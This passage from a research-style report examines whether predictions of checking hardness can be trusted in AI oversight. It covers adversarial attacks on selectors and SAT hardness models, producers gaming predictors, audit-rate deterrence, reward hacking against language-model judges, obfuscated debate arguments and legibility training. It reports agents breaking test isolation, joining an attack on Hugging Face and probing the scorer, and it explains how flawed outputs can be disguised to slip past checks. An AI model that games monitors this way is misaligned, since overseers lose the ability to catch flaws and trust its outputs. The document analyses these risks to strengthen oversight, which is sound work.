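Random changes alone misled the network on 56% of the DS2 instances and 97% of the DS4 instances. The search then succeeded on 33% and 57% of the remaining instances, respectively. The DS4 network was far more fragile despite being slightly more accurate on ordinary test instances, so good test accuracy did not indicate robustness.

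Summary statistics would hardly reveal these changes. In DS2, a typical successful attack altered 92 of the 120 items but changed their total size by only 4 units, and a statistical test didn't distinguish the new item sizes from the old ones.

Part of the fragility comes from the packing rules rather than the network. For 61% of the DS2 instances on which the search succeeded, every error it found occurred because a different rule became the better one while the network's prediction stayed the same. For 27%, every error occurred because the network wrongly changed its prediction, and the rest had errors of both types. Any selector would struggle if a change of a few units can reverse which rule packs better.

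The experiment also differs from runtime prediction because the selector chooses rules by how well they pack, not how long they take. The search maximised the network's confidence in its errors, not the number of bins they wasted, which may have been small.

### Formulas that look alike but differ in hardness

Industrial SAT formulas are scarce, so researchers have built generators that imitate them. *G2SAT* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits the clauses of real formulas into single-literal pieces and trains a graph neural network to merge the pieces again. Merging them in new ways gives new formulas. The new formulas' averages were within 18% of the originals' on six statistics of the formulas' graphs, such as how strongly the variables cluster. Solvers ranked similarly on the real and generated formulas, but the paper did not check whether the running times matched.

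In *HardSATGEN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) timed the solver CaDiCaL on 14 industrial formulas and on copies from several generators. The originals took between 14 and 411 seconds, while the G2SAT copies of each averaged under a second. Community Attachment is an older generator that tries to match only the clustering into groups, and HardSATGEN is Li and colleagues' own. The table gives average times for five of the originals.

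| Original | Time | G2SAT copies | Community Attachment copies | HardSATGEN copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mp1-2 | 57 s | 0.7 s | 569 s | 50 s |
| mp1-3 | 411 s | 0.7 s | 0.3 s | 579 s |
| sp4-2 | 202 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 113 s |
| lec-6 | 307 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 319 s |
| lec-7 | 33 s | 0.7 s | 152 s | 35 s |

*HardCore Generation* (2024) gives a simple reason why copies can be so easy to solve. A formula is unsatisfiable if any subset of its clauses is, and a minimal unsatisfiable subset is called a core. Random merging easily creates a tiny core, such as the four-clause formula from the first section, and a solver that finds it can stop. Adding those four clauses to 5,000 others increases the number of clauses by less than 0.1% and hardly alters the graph, but it gives the formula a three-step refutation. HardSATGEN keeps the original's core intact and breaks up any small new core by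 adding a fresh variable to one of its clauses.

Graph statistics therefore don't determine hardness. A model that relied on them would overestimate how long the G2SAT copies take to solve. This error would be harmless, since the overseer would only prepare for a longer wait than necessary.

But the same step works in reverse. Breaking the small core of an easy formula can make it much harder while barely changing its statistics. You et al. did this to formulas from another older generator, almost all of which were trivially unsatisfiable. They repeatedly ran a solver for a short time and, if it found a refutation, removed one clause from the core. This removed few clauses and had little effect on the graph statistics, but made the formulas significantly harder.

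*HardCore Generation* instead adds one literal at a time to break small cores. Its formulas took 176% as long to solve as the originals on average. Formulas from the *W2SAT* generator, which Wen and Yu (2023) designed to match graph statistics, took close to 0% of the originals' time.

Some of the Community Attachment copies also took far longer to solve than their originals, but solving times varied enormously among copies of the same formula. Other statistics, such as how often a variable's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, differed considerably from those of the originals, so a model might have been able to tell the copies apart from them.

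None of these projects tested whether its formulas would mislead a hardness model. Probing features would probably distinguish the easy formula from the hard one in many of the pairs, because a two-second run of a clause-learning solver should finish a formula that takes under a second but not one that takes minutes.

### Slow instances that look quick

*Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) comes closest to testing both aims at once. It attacked NeuroSAT, a neural network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable, by making small changes to formulas, and then timed two ordinary solvers, MiniSat and Glucose, on the results. Unsatisfiable formulas became quicker to solve. Satisfiable ones took MiniSat longer, while Glucose needed about the same time. Some of the changed formulas therefore misled NeuroSAT and also slowed MiniSat,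 but NeuroSAT doesn't predict running time, and the attack wasn't designed to increase it.

Fravel and colleagues' best SAT formula might also mislead some hardness models, though they tested none. It has as many variables and clauses as the random formulas, and its variables occur about as unevenly. A random forest trained only on the random 1,000-clause formulas would underestimate its time at least 170-fold, because a forest never predicts more than the longest run in its training data. But it would underestimate any unusually slow formula for the same reason, even one that looked nothing like the rest. A model with probing features could still rank this formula as the hardest, because a two-second probe would finish all the random formulas but not this one.

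Their search could be used to mislead a model if it maximised a different quantity, such as the measured log time minus the predicted log time. The probes described earlier take about six seconds per formula, so probing 100,000 formulas would take about 167 processor-hours. The formulas would also have to take the solver much longer than two seconds to be slow despite looking easy to the probes. At a minute each, solving them would add about 1,700 processor-hours per search. A university group could get this much computing time, so the lack of a published success is only weak evidence that the attack would fail.

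### Retraining on the new instances

The obvious defence against such attacks is to add the new instances to the training data. Hart and colleagues suggest this for their selector but didn't test it. Their search produced more than 25 million misclassified instances from 293 originals for DS2 and 4.5 million from 29 originals for DS4, so the instances are much less varied than you would expect from the totals.

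*HardCore Generation* did test retraining with a runtime model like SATzilla's. Adding three generated formulas for each original reduced the model's average error by 20 to 50%. With 500 original formulas from circuit checking, the error fell by 36%. Adding W2SAT's easy copies to the same 500 made almost no difference, so new formulas seem to help only if they are realistically hard. The test formulas came from the same source as the originals, and none were designed to mislead the retrained model.

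More varied training data may help on unfamiliar instances too. *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models* (2026) studied selectors that choose among numerical optimisation programs. When one program dominated a benchmark, a selector trained only on that benchmark mostly learned to pick that program, in one case 96% of the time. Selectors trained on all the benchmarks together transferred better to real-world problems.

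Retraining also requires running the solver on every new instance. If a thousand instances each reach a one-hour timeout, the runs use a thousand processor-hours and give only lower bounds on the true solving times.

Retraining cannot help a model distinguish slow instances from quick ones if their features are the same. Suppose a group of formulas has identical feature values, but 1% take 1,000 seconds and the rest take 1 second. A model that predicts the average log time will predict about 1 second for all of them. If slow formulas are added until they make up half the group, the retrained model will predict about 32 seconds for every formula. Its error on the slow ones falls from a factor of nearly 1,000 to about 32, but it now overestimates the quick ones by a factor of about 32. The model could only separate the two kinds with a new feature that differs between them, such as the result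 of a longer probe.

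## A producer that knows the predictor, and the overseer's replies

A producer that knows how the overseer predicts hardness can shape its outputs to influence the prediction. Whether it gains by making them look easy or hard depends on what the overseer does with the prediction. The producer doesn't have to intend this, because training that rewards accepted outputs favours any feature that helps get them accepted, including features that fool the predictor.

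### Four policies

Suppose an overseer receives 100 outputs. Of these, 70 are sound and easy to check, 20 are sound but hard to check, and 10 are flawed. A completed check always reveals any flaw in the output. The predictor identifies all 20 of the sound outputs that are hard to check, but the producer can make its flawed outputs look easy or hard to check.

If the overseer skips checks that it expects to take too long and accepts those outputs, the producer's best response is to make every flawed output look hard to check. The producer doesn't have to deceive the predictor, because unnecessary complications can make an output actually hard to check. Honest producers of hard work lose nothing at first, since the overseer accepts their 20 outputs too. But a third of the unchecked outputs are flawed, which gives users a reason to distrust all of them.

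If the overseer instead rejects outputs that look hard to check, a flawed output can get through only if it looks easy. If it is as easy as it looks, the check will find the flaw. If it is slow to check, it gets through only if the overseer accepts outputs whose checks time out, so the overseer should reject those too. No flawed output then gets through, but the overseer loses all 20 sound outputs that are hard to check. Honest producers can try to rewrite these outputs so they are easier to check. When they can't, their best response is to avoid difficult work, which may be what the overseer most needed an AI for.

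The overseer can also demand a proof for any output that looks hard or times out. A producer with a flawed output can then try to prove a weaker statement that the output satisfies, so someone still has to check the specification. Honest producers have to do the extra work of writing proofs, and some sound outputs may have no short proof. If honest producers can prove 12 of their 20 hard outputs, the overseer loses the other 8.

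Finally, the overseer can ignore the prediction and audit a random 20% of all outputs, letting each check run to the end. The producer then gains nothing by changing the prediction. Honest producers only have to wait for an occasional long check. On average, the audits catch two of the ten flawed outputs.

| Policy | Flawed outputs accepted | Sound outputs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept hard-looking outputs unchecked | 10 | 0 |
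| Reject hard-looking outputs and timeouts | 0 | 20 |
| Demand a proof for them | 0, if the specification is right | 8 |
| Audit 20% of all outputs at random | 8 | 0 |

Random audits do badly here because the table fixes the number of flawed outputs at ten. They are more useful if a penalty leads the producer to submit fewer flawed outputs.

### Looking easy and being easy

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) study a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can pay to change the features it uses. In their example, the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do at school. Once parents know that a school counts books in its admissions, they can buy books and leave them unread.

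Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so any change that secures acceptance for less than 2 is worth making. Suppose children from homes with more than 50 books do well, and each book costs 0.02 in these units. Parents will then buy up to 99 books to get in. The Jury can allow for this by requiring 150. Families that start with at least 51 books buy enough to qualify, and the others don't find it worthwhile. The Jury sorts every child correctly, but a family with 60 books has to buy 90 more just to be accepted. An overseer that tightens its limit on predicted checking time to allow for disguises likewise makes honest producers do extra work to get their outputs accepted.

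Hardt and colleagues prove that a good rule can be learned efficiently when the cost function for changing features has a simple form, but that finding one is NP-hard in general. They also argue against relying on keeping the rule secret, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. A producer trained on the overseer's decisions receives that information automatically.

Their model scores the Jury on the Contestant's original features, so every change counts as gaming. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) points out that some effort is real self-improvement, and *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) formalizes the distinction. Buying books and leaving them unread changes the feature but not what it was supposed to measure. A producer improves a program when it splits a tangled function into parts that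 the verifier can check separately, but games the predictor when it adds padding that lowers only the predicted time, like the one-literal clauses that lower a random formula's clause-to-variable ratio.

The 2019 paper also proves that anyone who successfully rewards improvement must have solved a non-trivial problem of causal inference. A hardness model learns only which features correlate with quick checks, so an overseer would still need to know which ones cause them. Short functions, for example, might correlate with quick checks only because careful programmers write them. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), agents close to the threshold prefer an easy manipulation that may fail to a harder improvement that is certain to work. If producers behave similarly, an overseer should expect most gaming among outputs near its time limit.

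Some features are also easier to fake than others. Padding takes almost no effort, and breaking a formula's small core hardly changes its graph statistics. Probing features are probably the hardest to fake, because the output has to behave like an easy one when a solver runs on it. But probes protect only against outputs that look easier than they are. They don't help an overseer that skips hard checks, because a probe will correctly show that a needlessly complicated output is slow.

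When the verifier is a language model, the producer may only need to sound right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, finds that training a model against its own judgements, without reference answers, can make its answers more convincing but no more correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes the same effect in models trained on mathematics problems with rewards from a language-model judge, because convincing the judge was often easier than solving the problem. Training two models to argue against each other in front of the judge reduced the effect.

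### How often to audit

Suppose a flawed output that the overseer accepts gains the producer g compared with honest work, and one that the overseer catches costs it F. The overseer audits an output with probability a, and an audit detects a flaw with probability d. The producer's expected payoff from submitting a flaw is then

(1 − a·d)·g − a·d·F

Honest work has a payoff of 0 on this scale, so honesty pays when

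a·d ≥ g/(g + F)

With g = 1 and F = 9, the right-hand side is 0.1. If audits find half of all flaws, the overseer has to audit at least 20% of outputs.

An overseer that uses a hardness model to save time might audit only 5% of the outputs that look hard. Its chance of catching a flaw in one of those outputs is then 0.025, and the producer's expected payoff from the flaw is 0.75. If the overseer instead audits 20% of outputs, whatever the model predicts, that payoff falls to 0, and at any higher rate the producer does strictly better by being honest.

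This floor may take little more time than the selective policy. Suppose 80 of 100 outputs look easy and take 1 minute each to check, while 20 look hard and take 10 minutes each. Auditing half of the easy outputs and 5% of the hard ones takes 50 minutes on average. Flaws in the easy outputs then have a payoff of −1.5, so the producer puts all its flaws in the hard ones. Auditing 20% of all outputs takes 56 minutes on average and removes the incentive to concentrate flaws in the hard ones.

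Audits probably find a smaller share of the flaws in outputs that are hard to check. If they find only a quarter of those flaws, the overseer has to audit 40% of the hard outputs. If they find less than a tenth, even auditing every hard output isn't enough at this penalty. A prediction of hardness is therefore a reason to audit hard outputs more often, provided it isn't the only trigger for an audit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those triggered by warnings, so that agents don't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

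A flaw in a program that stays in use may come up for audit more than once. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and detects a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 32% in one year and about 69% over three. If the chance of detection is 2.5% per audit round, the cumulative chance passes 10% after five rounds. These calculations assume independent rounds, but the same verifier may well miss the same flaw every time.

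Audits can also condemn sound work. If this happens with probability f and costs an honest producer F, honest work has an expected payoff of −a·f·F, and the condition becomes

a·(d·(g + F) − f·F) ≥ g

With f = 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, the required audit rate rises from 20% to about 31%. At that rate, honest producers lose an average of 0.56 per output, more than half of what a producer would gain from an undetected flaw. Producers who do difficult work bear most of this loss, because language-model judges reject more correct answers on harder problems.

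In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) derive a deterrence condition of the same form for institutions that check applicants' claims, such as lenders. In one of their examples, honest improvement costs an applicant 0.6, faking an asset report costs 0.2, and being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than going undetected. The applicant fakes when the chance of detection is 5%, because the expected cost of faking is then only 0.3, but improves when the chance is 40%, which raises that cost to 1.0.

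They find that, because audits have false positives, total welfare is highest when audits are just intensive enough to deter gaming. They also show that a firm prefers severe penalties and few checks if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, whereas a social planner prefers milder penalties and more checks. An AI overseer has the same choice, since a 5% audit rate would satisfy the original condition if the penalty were 39 instead of 9.

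How much time reviewers have also matters. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find that partial investment in AI monitoring can create congestion instead of deterrence. When people have little time to review flagged cases, the false positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

The simple condition covers one producer and known probabilities. With several agents, the problem can be much harder. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that, even with two agents, deciding whether any audit policy can make truthful reporting worthwhile is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT formula. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) gives efficient audit policies for a related model but lists noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

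### What a penalty means for an AI system

A fine deters people because they want to keep their money. For an AI system in training, the penalty is a low reward, which changes the model so that it produces similar outputs less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in this broader sense: an agent has an incentive for a behaviour if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the agent reasons about rewards.

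The deterrence condition then compares average rewards. If flawed outputs earn 0.75 on average and honest ones earn 0, training favours flawed outputs even though nobody, including the model, intended this. At a 5% audit rate, raising the penalty above 39 would make flawed outputs earn less on average than honest ones, but only one flawed output in 40 would receive the penalty. The model might need a very large number of training outputs to learn from such a rare signal.

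After training, a penalty can't change the model unless someone trains it again. The overseer can still withdraw a model it catches, but this deters the model only if its behaviour already depends on such consequences. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* assumes that punishment is impossible and relies on test episodes that resemble the real task. An agent that is unsure whether it is being tested may either reveal that it is misaligned or behave as the overseer wants.

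Penalties can also weaken the auditor. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, training shapes both a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to inspect them. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer and pays for each audit and each false alarm. As a stronger penalty makes bad answers rarer, audits mostly add costs, so training reduces auditing. At the model's equilibrium,

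share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

With a reward of 1 and costs of 0.1 and 0.2, the share is 75%. The solver's penalty doesn't appear in the formula. Doubling the difference between the solver's rewards for good and caught answers halves the audit rate and leaves the share at 75%.

An overseer can avoid this by committing to a fixed audit rate. Agarwal and colleagues instead adjust both sets of rewards during training, partly because the equilibrium isn't generally stable. In their experiments with a small coding model, adjusting the rewards reduced hallucinations on programming benchmarks by as much as 52%.

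AI agents may also work hard to find out how the overseer scores them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, describes an extreme example. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to want mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached their results, a check that OpenAI apparently hadn't implemented.

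No hardness model was involved, so the incident doesn't show how agents would respond to one, but it is a reason not to depend on keeping the predictor secret. Many of the agents also had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, so they couldn't pass by working honestly. This makes g larger in the deterrence condition. An overseer can lower g by rewarding honest reports that a task can't be done. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the incident, adds that agents have every reason to attack an audit they believe in and can reach. Audits should therefore run where the producer can't alter them.

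### Flaws that nobody can locate

Audits deter only if they find a reasonable share of flaws, and a producer can make that share tiny even if it doesn't know where its own mistake is. The evidence comes from debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, in tests with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

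Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because it has none smaller than some number X and none larger than X. At least one of the statements about X is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, since a judge might see that it hides a much harder problem than an honest argument does. However, they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

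A judge who samples steps from a long argument can rarely tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one, because almost all of the obfuscated argument's steps are correct too. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking ten random steps finds the flaw 1% of the time. With g = 1, the penalty would have to be at least 99 even if the overseer audited every argument this way.

A hardness model would help little here, because it could correctly predict that both arguments will take very long to check without distinguishing the sound one from the flawed one. Rejecting both would mean losing the sound one. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in trusting conclusions that they can't support with an argument short and simple enough for a layperson to verify.

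### Training for outputs that are easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to reward real improvements in checkability. They first trained a model on grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

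They then trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. They also trained a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, they retrained the verifier with the new solutions included.

Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no person took part in the training. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the flaws in them grew subtler. However, Kirchner and colleagues say this part of the study had design problems.

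The method worked with verifiers that had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only 1/10,000. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases. The training also needs problems with known answers, which an overseer may not have for the work it most wants to check.

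Training the model to be checkable made its solutions clearer but less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give its accuracy as about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They avoid this "legibility tax" by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the answer.

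In their tests with smaller models, the solver was right on 57.0% of problems and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. Their version of the single-model method reached only 22.3%, though they note that having no chance to reason before writing its solution may have lowered its score. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. If people do, an overseer could let producers solve hard problems in their own way and ask for a checkable version afterwards. The overseer would then lose less by rejecting whatever remains hard to check.

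### Debates that reject fragile arguments

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues change the rules of debate so that an obfuscated argument loses. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, without having to locate any mistake. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. A human judges only the simplest claims at the end. If neither debater can locate the flaw, the prover can't show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong, so the estimator wins.

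Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average, though not necessarily on every question, with computing power comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can win only if its argument is also stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. If the only argument it can find is correct but unstable, the protocol rejects that argument. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

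In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) obtain a stronger guarantee with simpler rules. The first debater splits the claim and states which subclaims are true. The second either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or picks a subclaim to dispute. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question separately.

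In one of their examples, a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the first debater says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. Checking one of the 66 at random then exposes a false statement at least a quarter of the time, which is enough to deter a false claim at the earlier penalty of 9. But if the first debater lists only 50 supporting papers, a single false entry could overturn the conclusion, and a random check might find it only 2% of the time, which is too rarely to deter a false claim at that penalty. The rules therefore let the second debater win by showing that the argument is this sensitive to small errors.

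The saving grows when the subclaims have their own subclaims. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom after five levels. If a random choice at each level follows a false claim at least a quarter of the time, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. About 5,000 debates would then have a 99% chance of finding one.

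Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only use human judgement by asking for verdicts on individual claims. Correct arguments that depend on every step, such as mathematical proofs, remain a problem under these rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for subclaims that rest on many imperfect pieces of evidence.
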